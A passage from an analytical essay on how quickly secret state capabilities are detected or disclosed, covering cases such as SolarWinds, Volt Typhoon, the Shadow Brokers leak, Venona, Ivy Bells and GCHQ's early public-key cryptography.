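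Snake is a Russian spying tool. American and allied agencies say that Russia's security service, the FSB, finished the first versions in early 2004. The German company G Data described it publicly in February 2014, ten years later. The agencies formally attributed it to a particular FSB unit in May 2023, when the FBI also disabled it on American computers. But the US government said in 2023 that it had been investigating Snake and related tools for nearly 20 years, so it may have detected Snake within only a year or two.

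The SolarWinds operation became public much faster, with a disclosure lag of about nine months from first use. The altered software began reaching customers in March 2020, and about 18,000 of them installed it. In December the security company FireEye investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account and traced the break-in to SolarWinds. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. The operation could have become public sooner. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from its SolarWinds server in May 2020. The department called in outside experts and asked SolarWinds about it, but nobody found the cause.

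In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to take over iPhones through invisible messages. Kaspersky noticed unusual traffic from its own employees' phones in early 2023 and disclosed the attack that June. The oldest traces were from 2019, about four years before the disclosure. Restarting a phone removed the spying program, so the researchers had to reconstruct much of the attack from phone backups and network traffic. Russia's FSB blamed the NSA on the day of the announcement and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied. Kaspersky did not attribute the attack to anyone.

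Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, entered American power, water, transport and communications networks. When Microsoft and the American government named the group in May 2023, they immediately attributed it to China. Microsoft said the group had been active since mid-2021, but American agencies said in February 2024 that it had been inside some networks for at least five years. This raised the minimum delay between intrusion and disclosure from two years to about four. The intruders mostly used the networks' own administrative tools and stolen passwords, so there was often no malware to find. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage in a future conflict, since many of the targets had little value for spying. China denied involvement, though the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting.

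### Chinese accusations against the United States

China has published its own investigations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's official time. According to the ministry, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a messaging flaw in employees' foreign-made phones, used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers from April 2023, and deployed 42 hacking tools between August 2023 and June 2024. If these dates are right, the ministry disclosed the operation about three and a half years after it began. The ministry did not say clearly when it discovered the operation.

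The accusation is plausible, because a national time service is an obvious intelligence target and the account is specific. The published evidence is weaker on who did it. Chinese investigators cited one tool's close resemblance to DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking framework. But the Shadow Brokers released DanderSpritz in 2017, so any capable intelligence service could have studied or reused it by 2022. The United States has not confirmed the operation, and outsiders cannot examine the centre's computers.

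A 2022 report from the Chinese company Pangu Lab has better evidence. Pangu said it had found a backdoor, a hidden means of entry, on a Chinese organisation's computer in 2013 but could not operate it without the attacker's private key. The Shadow Brokers later published a key that fitted. If Pangu's date is right, the backdoor could not have been copied from the leak, because it was found first, and this is strong evidence of an NSA operation. It would also mean that someone in China had the sample for several years before they could identify its owner, and that the public learned of it about nine years after it was found.

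Chinese investigators made a similar case in 2022 about the hacking of Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. They reported that most of the 41 tools they found matched or resembled leaked NSA tools, and that the hackers took American holidays off. The holidays are weak evidence, because a careful impostor could take the same days off. American accusations deserve the same scrutiny, since the US government also withholds much of its evidence. But they are usually easier to check, because private companies in several countries often publish samples and technical details of the same operations.

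### Sabotage, espionage and dormant access compared

| Case | Purpose | Earliest date | Rival's detection | Disclosure lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fast16 | Disguised sabotage | 2005 (built) | Unknown | 12 years for the name, almost 21 for the function |
| Stuxnet | Disguised sabotage | 2007 (used) | Unknown | Just under 3 years |
| Equation Group | Espionage | 2001 (used) | Unknown | About 14 years |
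| Snake | Espionage | 2004 (built) | Possibly mid-2000s | 10 years |
| SolarWinds | Espionage | March 2020 (used) | December 2020 | 9 months |
| Operation Triangulation | Espionage | 2019 (used) | Early 2023 | About 4 years |
| Volt Typhoon | Dormant access | 2019 or earlier (used) | By May 2023 | At least 4 years |
| National Time Service Center | Espionage, according to China | March 2022 (used) | Unknown | About 3.5 years |

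Sabotage that wipes computers or cuts off power is the quickest to discover, since the victim knows within minutes that something is wrong. Disguised sabotage takes longer to discover. Broken centrifuges and failed simulations are noticeable, but both also happen without sabotage, so the victims could attribute them to ordinary causes.

A spying program has to send what it steals back to its owner, which gives defenders repeated chances to catch it. Kaspersky found Triangulation through network traffic, and the Justice Department saw the SolarWinds intruders' traffic but misread it. Dormant access produces the least evidence, because an intruder who logs in occasionally with a valid password, copies little and breaks nothing looks much like an employee. I expect dormant access to go undetected longest on average, although Volt Typhoon is only one case and nobody knows how many similar intrusions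 remain.

The number of machines infected seems to affect how long software stays hidden at least as much as its purpose does. SolarWinds' altered software reached thousands of organisations and went undetected for nine months, and the fast-spreading Stuxnet went undetected for a year. fast16, which was built to stay inside the target's network, remained unexplained for two decades. Some of the difference is due to better defences, which improved between 2005 and 2020. But a state can choose to attack only a few machines, and that may be enough for the capabilities that matter most to a rival.

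## Discovery by spying on the rival's own operators

Codebreaking leaves no traces on a rival's computers, but the rival may still discover it by spying on the codebreakers or on the people they inform. An intelligence service that gets into hackers' servers can likewise see which tools they use, whom they attack and what they steal.

Intelligence services call this fourth-party collection. In the NSA's vocabulary, second parties are its closest allies and third parties are other services that cooperate with it. The fourth party is a foreign service that supplies information without knowing it. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) describes an active and a passive form. An active collector breaks into the servers that the foreign service uses to control its tools, while a passive collector copies the data those tools steal as it crosses the internet. According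 to SecurityWeek, Kaspersky suspects that a group called ProjectSauron can collect passively without access to the computers at either end.

Fourth-party collection can reveal a capability years before the public hears of it. Hackers' servers may hold tools that they have used on only a few victims or not at all. Attribution is easier because the spying state already knows whose servers it is watching when it finds a tool. As with other secret sources, it usually keeps quiet to protect its access.

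### How the Allies learned that Germany was reading their convoy cipher

In late 1941 Britain and the United States began sending many messages about Atlantic convoys in Naval Cypher No. 3. A clerk looked up the four-figure number for each word or phrase in a code book, then disguised it with another number from a printed table. Clerks used the same parts of the table too often, which made the cipher weak.

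In a simplified version, the clerk subtracts the table number from the code number digit by digit, without borrowing. Two clerks disguise the code numbers 4821 and 3107 with the same table number, 5566, and send 9365 and 8641. A codebreaker who subtracts the second message from the first in the same way gets 1724, which is also the difference between 4821 and 3107. The table number cancels out, so anyone who knows one code number can work out the other.

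B-Dienst, the German navy's radio intelligence service, put a special team on the cipher on 24 January 1942. According to NSA's *German Naval Communications Intelligence*, the team read almost all the traffic in February and March, and about 80% from June to mid-December. Headquarters then radioed the convoys' expected positions to its U-boats using the Enigma machine, which the Allies had broken, so the Allies could sometimes read their own secrets in German messages.

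| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 1942 | B-Dienst is reading the cipher extensively |
| 29 July 1942 | A German message repeats information that the Allies had sent in the cipher on 8 July |
| August 1942 | British codebreakers discover the problem, according to the historian Ralph Erskine |
| 15 December 1942 | The Allies start disguising which part of the table each message uses, which sets B-Dienst back until February |
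| 18 February 1943 | American codebreakers become suspicious |
| Mid-May 1943 | The Americans find proof |
| 10 June 1943 | The Allies replace the cipher |

The July message is the earliest case involving this cipher in a 1943 British list, which appears in the HyperWar Foundation's *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*. The date fits Erskine's account, but it is the date the Germans sent the message, not when the British understood what it meant.

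The American codebreakers apparently had to make the discovery again. On the night of 18 February 1943, U-boat headquarters moved two groups of submarines and formed a third, all within half an hour. The new lines were well placed to catch convoy ON 166, which had just changed course. The codebreakers warned the navy's high command on 26 February but could not prove anything. The US Navy's history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, explains that the Germans might have learned about a convoy from agents, aircraft or other sources.

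The proof came from convoy HX 237. A German message gave its position late on 6 May as 43°57'N, 48°25'W, with a speed of 9.3 knots. The codebreakers received only some of the Allies' own convoy messages, so they needed access to the navy's files, where they found an escort ship's report in Naval Cypher No. 3 giving 43°56'N, 48°27'W and 9.5 knots at exactly the same time. The positions were less than two nautical miles apart, and the German one was simply the middle of a square on the German navy's map.

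German carelessness helped. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, another part of the American history, lists three to five suspected or confirmed cases of compromise a month from January to April 1943, and 15 in May. The U-boats were losing badly, and headquarters was passing them everything it had, at the risk of exposing its best source. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the stakes had risen and the Germans accepted less stealth.

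From February 1942, the British took about six months to detect that the cipher was broken, and American codebreakers took 15. The cipher was replaced ten months after the British discovery and less than a month after the American proof.

### Why replacement took ten months

*Revealed* (Joseph, 2002) quotes Erskine blaming logistics, poor organisation and divided responsibility. He called the change "just a printing job". Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had assigned only two people to help the Admiralty protect its ciphers, and one of them was Bletchley's busy head.

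The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945) makes replacing the code book look harder. The Admiralty had no spare edition to set aside for British and American use, and it had to get new material to ships across the world. Meanwhile, it changed the main table more often, every 15 days from September 1942 and every ten from February 1943. In May 1943 it asked the US Navy to let American escorts use the standard British cipher, but the Americans refused. The two navies did not begin using a shared secure cipher machine in the North Atlantic until that November.

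Poor sharing of information also mattered. According to the American history, nobody seemed to know how many times the two navies repeated a message, or in which ciphers, and without proof people were naturally reluctant to order an expensive change.

The American proof may not have caused the replacement. The American history credits it, but the Admiralty had already planned to introduce a new code book for British use on 1 June, and later agreed that the new book should also replace the shared cipher that day. On that account, the shared cipher was replaced nine days late.

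The Americans then seem to have drawn a wrong conclusion by the same method. In October and November 1943 they again found convoy positions in German messages and decided that the replacement, Naval Cypher No. 5, was also broken. The Admiralty's review, which draws on German files and interrogations, and the NSA's study both conclude that the Germans never read it. Judging by the American evidence itself, the Germans probably got the information from Allied broadcasts. In the October case, an escort had asked for the position to be broadcast to merchant ships, whose code the Germans could read. In the November case, the Germans knew the route for ships that had fallen behind, which the Allies had also broadcast, but not the convoy's own route. Intercepted messages can therefore show that a rival has obtained secret information without showing how.

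The delay added to Allied shipping losses, but it is uncertain by how much. The NSA's study puts losses to Atlantic U-boats at 360,000 tons a month while the Germans were reading the cipher and 60,000 tons a month after June 1943. Much of that drop must have had other causes, because the U-boats were already failing in May, when their intelligence had never been better.

### The NSA's list of other states' hackers

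Hackers also watch one another on the computers they attack. *King of the hill* (Guerrero-Saade, 2020) describes how they check a victim's machine for other intruders so they can have it to themselves. Allied services can settle such conflicts in private, but rivals have to look for each other.

The NSA scripts in the Shadow Brokers leak that checked computers for other intruders came from a unit called Territorial Dispute. The Hungarian research laboratory CrySyS Lab and the company Ukatemi analysed them in 2018 (Paganini, 2018, *Leaked NSA dump contains tools developed by NSA Territorial Dispute*). The scripts looked for a few telltale file names or Windows settings for each hacking group. A match could produce an instruction to withdraw or ask for help, including when the other intruder was friendly. The NSA had good reason to check, because another intelligence service on the same machine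 might steal its tools or attract the owner's attention.

The Hungarian researchers could not match all 45 signatures on the list to groups publicly known in 2018. DarkUniverse was one of the unknowns. Another was signature 37, which the researchers tentatively linked to Iron Tiger, a Chinese group. In April 2020 Guerrero-Saade instead matched it to a previously undescribed group, probably Iranian, which he called Nazar. Nazar may have been active since 2008. If the Shadow Brokers' files date from 2013, the NSA could recognise Nazar at least six years before the public heard of it.

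The list does not show how the NSA obtained each signature. Some may have come from spying on the hackers' own servers, but others could have come from allies or from examining attacked American computers.

### Dutch, Israeli and Russian penetrations

The clearest reported case of watching hackers at work is Dutch. In January 2018 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in the summer of 2014. The Dutch also took over a security camera in the corridor of the university building near Red Square where the group worked, and used it to photograph the people who came in. They reportedly saw the group attack the US State Department in November 2014 and the Democratic National Committee, the Democratic Party's governing body, in 2015, and they alerted the Americans. The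 public learned of the attack on the committee in June 2016.

The report relied on anonymous Dutch and American sources, and the Dutch government did not confirm it. It is still fairly credible, because the sources came from two countries and a senior NSA official had publicly described the fight to expel the State Department intruders. If it is accurate, the Dutch could identify the group from the start by its members' faces as well as its code.

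The evidence for the Israeli case is weaker. In October 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Israeli hackers had entered the network of the Russian security company Kaspersky in 2014. They reportedly saw Russian government hackers using Kaspersky's antivirus software, installed on computers around the world, to search for American secrets, and told the NSA. Kaspersky had found an intruder in its network in 2015 and published a report that June without saying which country was responsible. It denied helping Russian intelligence and said its software had picked up NSA code from one user's computer during a normal malware scan, and that it had deleted the code. The break-in is well established, but the claim about Russian searches comes from anonymous officials whose governments were in conflict with Russia. About two years passed between Israel's reported warning and the newspaper story.

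Turla, the Russian group behind Snake, went further and used another service's operation as its own. In June 2019 Symantec reported that Turla had taken over servers belonging to OilRig, an Iranian hacking group, and used them in a January 2018 attack. That October the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that Turla had used Iranian tools and servers, and said the Iranians were almost certainly unaware of it. This is the best supported of these cases because two governments publicly confirmed the account and a private company independently published part of it.

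It also shows how easily such operations can mislead investigators. In early 2018 the British agency described two hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus, as Turla's, but by October 2019 it had concluded that they were originally Iranian. A victim who found one of the tools could have been partly right to blame either Iran, where it originated, or Russia, whose hackers also used it.

### When a rival captures a tool and uses it

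Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, used NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers released them. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) dates the group's first use of DoublePulsar, which gives hackers a hidden way into Windows computers, to March 2016. The Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April 2017, according to CERT-EU (2019), the European Union institutions' computer emergency team. Symantec's *Buckeye* adds that the group's versions differed from the leaked ones, which makes it less likely that the group got them from an early copy of the leak. Symantec published its findings in May 2019, and its researcher Eric Chien told CBS News it was surprising that the group had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing.

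Symantec thinks Buckeye may have captured the code when the NSA attacked Chinese computers, and then built its own version. Symantec considers two other explanations less well supported, that Buckeye got into a poorly protected NSA server or that an insider gave it the tools (The Hacker News, 2019). Only the server explanation would make this a case of spying on the NSA's operators. If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, China learned of the tool by examining a computer the NSA had attacked.

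Jian, an exploit that gives an intruder full control of a Windows computer, has a similar history. A Chinese group, APT31, used it. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind it in March 2017, after the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught the exploit and reported it. In February 2021 Check Point reported that APT31 had copied Jian from EpMe, an NSA exploit that dated from 2013 at the latest. APT31 appeared to have made its copy in 2014. Check Point found that the copy included parts that served no purpose in it, so independent discovery is unlikely. It suggested that APT31 had captured the exploit during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, on a third party's network that both were watching, or by breaking into the NSA's own servers.

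| Tool or operation | Another service had it or knew of it by | Public knowledge | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DarkUniverse | 2013 | November 2019 | About 6 years |
| Nazar | 2013 | April 2020 | More than 6 years |
| EpMe | 2014 | April 2017 | More than 2 years |
| DoublePulsar | March 2016 | April 2017 | 13 months |
| Cozy Bear's attack on the Democrats | 2015 | June 2016 | 6 to 18 months |

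These gaps suggest that the time until public disclosure can greatly overstate how long a capability stays hidden from other services. China had EpMe about one year after the earliest known version, while the public learned of it after about four. But we know about the Buckeye and Jian cases only because the Chinese groups reused what they had captured and security companies noticed. A service that captured a tool and only used it to quietly protect its own computers would leave no such evidence, so there may be many more cases.

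### Access to one rival at a time

Fourth-party collection works only against a service that the watcher has penetrated. Dutch access to Cozy Bear revealed nothing about Russia's other hacking groups or China's. Access can also disappear at a bad time. In February 1942, just as B-Dienst was mastering the convoy cipher, the German navy added a fourth wheel to the U-boats' Enigma machines. The British could read very little of that traffic until December.

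Discoveries made this way are also hard to use in public. In most of these cases, the spying government did not choose to announce what it knew. The NSA's list became public through a theft, and anonymous sources revealed the Dutch and Israeli operations. *De Volkskrant* reported that Dutch officials were angry when Americans hinted in public at an ally's access to the Russian hackers. A government that catches a treaty violation this way may have to choose between proving the violation and keeping its access.

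## Discovery through moles, defectors and leaks

Even a capability that leaves no trace on a rival's computers needs people to build and run it, and any of them can reveal it. A broken cipher is useless until translators have read the messages and officials have read the translations, so more people learn the secret as it is used. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls the people inside a secure project its leakiest part. Scher therefore wants agreements on AI to include secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers.

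Moles, defectors and leakers reveal secrets to different audiences. A mole works inside one intelligence service while secretly serving another, and informs only that rival. A defector changes sides, and the service they left usually notices. Someone who leaks to the press informs everyone, so the secret's owner also learns that it is out.

### The chance of a leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a group can keep a secret. A simple version of the calculation is:

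chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If each person who knows the secret has a chance p of revealing it in a given year, each keeps quiet for that year with probability 1 − p. All n people who know it keep quiet for t years with probability (1 − p)^(n × t).

Grimes put p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year, at about four in a million, according to the University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot*. If 1,000 people must keep a secret for ten years, n × t is 10,000. The chance that nobody talks is 0.999996^10,000, or about 96%, so the chance of a leak is about 4%. The table shows the results for other group sizes and for a much higher value of p.

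| People who know | Leak within ten years, p = 4 in a million | Leak within ten years, p = 250 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 33% | Almost 100% |
| 100,000 | 98% | Almost 100% |

The higher value comes from Grimes's own data. He estimated p from three real scandals, and the critic Martin Robbins noted that two of them imply about five in a million and the third about 250 in a million. Robbins was writing in a discussion that nmrqip (2016) had started with *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, which identified a different problem. The original equation let the chance of exposure fall when the number of conspirators shrank over time, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation about a month later in *Correction*. The results for a constant number of people did not change.

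The formula also treats each person's risk as constant, but a loyal employee can run into debt or come to hate the work. People who leave still know the secret. If a programme of 1,000 people replaces a tenth of its staff each year, about 2,000 people know the secret after ten years, and n × t is about 15,000 instead of 10,000.

People's risks of leaking are not independent either. Spies recruit their friends, and everybody in an office works under the same security rules. Suppose many programmes each have 1,000 members for ten years, and p, the yearly chance that a member leaks, averages 100 in a million. If p is the same everywhere, 63% of the programmes will leak. If half are so well run that nobody talks, and p is twice the average in the rest, only 43% of all the programmes will leak.

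Grimes's data also cover only secrets that reached the public. They leave out secrets that never leaked, which makes p look too high, and secrets that a mole passed quietly to a rival, which makes p look too low.

### Venona

Venona was the American effort to read Soviet diplomatic and intelligence telegrams. Gene Grabeel, a former schoolteacher, began it on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. According to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), the colonel who ordered the work worried that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler.

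Like the Allied convoy cipher, the Soviet system combined a code book with added numbers. The Soviet numbers came from a one-time pad, a booklet of random digits whose pages clerks were supposed to use only once. Nobody can break such a cipher if it is used properly. But in early 1942 the Soviet cipher centre, under the strain of war, printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages. When two messages used the same page, the codebreakers could cancel out the random digits, as the Germans had done with the convoy cipher.

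Richard Hallock found the duplicates in Soviet trade messages in autumn 1943. A year later Cecil Phillips and his colleagues broke into another system, which turned out to belong to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. In 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner began to read parts of its messages. One message from 1944 listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb.

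Moscow had heard rumours by then. A White House aide, Lauchlin Currie, apparently told Soviet contacts in 1944 that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. That May, KGB clerks changed how they marked which page of the pad a message used. Benson and Warner think the change was cosmetic and meant to please worried superiors, but it made the codebreakers' work easier. Moscow had learned from the tip that a programme existed, but not which mistake it exploited.

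William Weisband, whom the KGB had recruited in 1934, joined Arlington Hall's Russian section as a language adviser in 1945. He was popular, had access to all the section's work on Soviet ciphers, and watched Meredith Gardner extract a list of atomic scientists from a KGB message. By 1947 he could have told Moscow that the Americans were reading KGB messages. But the Soviets had already sent nearly all the vulnerable telegrams and, according to the NSA's history of Venona, could not get them back.

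Weisband did more damage to the Americans' reading of current messages. After the war, American codebreakers had also broken ciphers used by the Soviet armed forces, police and industry, but the Soviets changed every one of them during 1948. Hatch and Benson (2000), in *The Korean War*, call this perhaps the most significant intelligence loss in American history and write that Weisband had revealed how far the Americans had got. Weisband always denied spying. Phillips, in Benson and Warner's volume, says the Americans do not know how or when Moscow discovered the flaw in the one-time pads, but believe that it learned of the flaw from Weisband and Kim Philby.

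Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, came to Washington in autumn 1949 and regularly received Venona translations as part of his job. He learned almost at once that the Americans and British had identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a spy. In October Moscow began warning American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee, and some escaped.

The following table shows when different people learned of Venona:

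| Date | Who learned |
| --- | --- |
| 1945–47 | Moscow, probably, through Weisband |
| Autumn 1947 | The FBI |
| Autumn 1949 | Moscow, in detail, through Philby |
| August 1952 | The CIA, in a formal briefing |
| 1986 | Readers of a memoir by the FBI's Robert Lamphere |
| July 1995 | The public, officially |

Philby was therefore reading the translations almost three years before the CIA's formal briefing. Moscow detected the codebreaking at most about three years after the first messages became readable in 1946. Lamphere's book made it public about 40 years after those first messages, and the official release came after 49 years.

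American secrecy also delayed the discovery of the leak. In late 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, who had worked for Soviet intelligence, told the FBI that the KGB knew something about the American codebreaking effort. But the Army did not tell the FBI about its codebreaking success until 1947. The Americans identified Weisband only in 1950, when the FBI followed leads from Venona to a Soviet agent who named him as a former contact. The government never charged him with espionage, but he served a year in prison for contempt after missing a grand jury hearing.

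Officials kept the decryption secret long after Moscow knew about it. Prosecutors did not use the decrypted messages in court, which is probably why Theodore Hall, a physicist who had spied at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, never stood trial. Benson and Warner find the secrecy understandable during the Korean War, but it left Americans arguing about the extent of Soviet espionage without the best evidence.

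### Ivy Bells

In Operation Ivy Bells, the US Navy, the NSA and the CIA tapped a Soviet military cable on the bed of the Sea of Okhotsk. According to ClearanceJobs, the operation began in October 1971, and the cable linked the Pacific Fleet's base at Petropavlovsk to headquarters on the mainland. The Soviets thought the cable was safe, so they did not encipher the messages that the tap recorded. Nothing in the public record suggests that they would have found the tap without help.

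Ronald Pelton worked for the NSA from 1965 to 1979. He went bankrupt in April 1979, resigned two months later and could not find steady work. On 14 January 1980 he telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington. The NSA's *A Spy Like Us* reports that the KGB interviewed him for more than 100 hours over the next five years and paid him $35,000. In October 1980 he spent four days with the KGB in Vienna and revealed the cable tap. A Soviet salvage ship raised the equipment in 1981.

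Detection took nine years and happened because Pelton needed money. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he sold what he remembered and stole no documents. Searching employees' bags would not have stopped him, and counting current staff would have missed him because he had already left.

Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who defected in 1985, exposed Pelton by telling the Americans about a former NSA employee whose name he could not remember. The FBI took a few months to identify Pelton, then questioned him in a hotel until he confessed. The Soviets had known about Ivy Bells for about five years by the time the Americans learned that Pelton was the source.

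The public learned of the tap around the time of Pelton's trial in 1986, more than 14 years after the tapping began. Even then, officials tried to limit what came out. *Pelton's 'Top-Secret' Intelligence Not So Secret*, a newspaper report from the time, reports that prosecutors in Baltimore said Pelton had given away a successful programme, while officials in Washington warned that press speculation about it might alert the Soviets.

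### Snowden, the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7

Pelton could sell only what he remembered, but an employee today can copy a whole archive and easily publish it online. In a Just Security essay, the law professor Peter Swire argues that agencies used to expect secrets to last for decades, and asks what would follow if many now last only months or a few years.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. The documents described PRISM, a program under which the NSA had obtained data from American internet companies since 2007, about six years before the disclosure. Rival intelligence agencies probably suspected something similar, since American companies have to obey American court orders, but they may not have known which companies took part or what data the NSA could get. Most of the documents described methods and did not include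 working programs, so rivals could avoid the internet services involved but could not copy the tools.

The Shadow Brokers' releases from August 2016 to 2017 included working tools. The most damaging was EternalBlue, which let an intruder run programs on a Windows computer by sending specially made messages through a file-sharing feature. Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* cites a *Washington Post* report that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) reports that people inside the agency worried about it long before the leak.

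The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. Many organisations had not installed the patch by May, when WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment, used a modified version of EternalBlue. WannaCry hit machines in more than 150 countries, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, and the United States later blamed North Korea. In June, NotPetya also used EternalBlue. It looked like another demand for payment but destroyed data, first in Ukraine and then at companies around the world. The American and British governments attributed it to Russia's military.

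Some rivals may have had EternalBlue before its public release. Fortune (2017) describes the Shadow Brokers as a group widely believed to be a front for the Russian government. If that is right, and somebody stole the files in 2013, Russia could have had the exploit for almost four years by then. The Chinese group Buckeye was also using related NSA tools by March 2016. But nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, former NSA hacker Jake Williams said they either were a well-placed insider or had stolen a great deal of operational data.

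In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents about hacking tools that included a limited amount of code. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data the previous spring. The range is wide because the CIA did not monitor what users did on the network that held the data. Staff shared administrators' passwords, and most of the sensitive cyber weapons were accessible to anyone on the network. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

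The leak let Symantec link a hacking group it had tracked since 2011 to the CIA, as Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020) reports. Outsiders had therefore been able to see some of the CIA's operations for about six years without knowing who ran them. A rival that found the same tools on its own computers may also have been unable to tell whose they were.

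The CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. The agency admitted in its report that if a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, it might still not have known. The number of published leaks is therefore a poor measure of how many secrets rivals have obtained.

| Capability | In use by | Public knowledge | Disclosure lag | Did a rival know earlier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
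| PRISM | 2007 | June 2013 | About 6 years | Probably suspected |
| EternalBlue | Early 2012 | April 2017 | More than 5 years | Probably, if the Shadow Brokers were Russian |
| CIA hacking tools | 2011 | March 2017 | About 6 years | Unknown |

### Do larger programmes leak sooner?

The Manhattan Project leaked early to the Soviet Union, the rival trying hardest to penetrate it, and hardly at all to anyone else. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. If all of them had known the secret for three years, Grimes's lower value of p would predict one or two leaks. Most workers had no idea what they were building, yet Los Alamos alone had at least four Soviet agents. Stalin knew about the bomb long before President Truman mentioned it to him in July 1945. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover reportedly first heard of the project in spring 1943, when his agents were eavesdropping on an American Communist.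 The public did not find out until August 1945.

Bletchley Park had about 9,000 staff by 1945. Germany never learned that they were reading its Enigma messages, and the British public learned only in 1974. At Grimes's lower value of p, a group that size would have only about one chance in three of keeping a secret from the public for 29 years. But the Soviet Union learned about the codebreaking during the war from John Cairncross, a Soviet agent on the staff. The CIA and West German intelligence also kept their ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, secret for decades, though it drew suspicion.

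Small programmes are not always safer from exposure. Very few people knew about Venona, but two of them were Soviet agents, and a single former employee ended Ivy Bells by betraying it.

Access seems to matter more than headcount. Thousands of Manhattan Project workers could have revealed little beyond the location of a factory, while the CIA employee who took the Vault 7 files had access to the work of an entire hacking centre. A larger staff still gives a rival more people to recruit, so it should leak sooner than a smaller one doing the same kind of work. These cases do not rule out an effect of size, because historians study famous secrets and cannot count the ones that never came out.

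## Discovery by independent researchers: the case of codebreaking

A new way of breaking a cipher can fit on a few sheets of paper, and the mathematicians who find it work in ordinary offices, so satellite photographs won't reveal it. Unless a rival state has a spy on the inside, its best chance of learning about the method is for someone else to discover it independently and publish it.

When independent researchers publish a codebreaking method that a state has kept secret, the state's rivals learn that the method exists and can change their ciphers. They may not learn until much later that the state already had it. The lag to rediscovery is the time from the secret discovery to the first independent publication, and the lag to exposure is the time from the secret discovery until outsiders learn that a state had the method first. People who protect messages care mostly about rediscovery,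 but an agreement that forbids a capability depends more on exposure, because a published paper is no evidence that a particular state has broken the rules.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The wartime ciphers described earlier needed a shared secret, such as a code book or a one-time pad, which somebody had to deliver in advance. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. A receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep secret a different one for unlocking them. Ellis had no formula for doing this, but Clifford Cocks, who had joined GCHQ about two months earlier, found one in November 1973. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson worked out how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that others were listening to.

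Cocks's formula is a special case of one still in use. In the general formula, the receiver picks two prime numbers, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with the number 3. To send the message 7, the sender cubes it to get 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The receiver raises 13 to the 27th power and divides by 55, and the remainder is the message, 7. The number 27 works because 3 × 27 = 81 is one more than a multiple of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. An eavesdropper knows 55 and 3 but has to split 55 into its primes to calculate 27. That is easy for 55, but no published method comes close to splitting a well-chosen number of 600 digits.

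Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public keys in November 1976, along with a method like Williamson's for agreeing on a key. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the general version of Cocks's formula, now called RSA. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, after people had been using the method for 20 years without knowing that GCHQ had it first.

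### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. The NSA had advised on the design, and neither organisation would explain how IBM had chosen the cipher's lookup tables. Critics suspected a hidden weakness, but IBM and the NSA were keeping secret a method of attack that the tables were meant to resist.

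The attack, differential cryptanalysis, compares two messages to cancel out the unknown key, much as German codebreakers did with the convoy cipher. Suppose two messages are 1100 and 1010. They differ in the middle two places, which codebreakers write as 0110. If a cipher flips each digit where its key has a 1, the key 0101 turns the messages into 1001 and 1111. These still differ by 0110, as they would under any other key.

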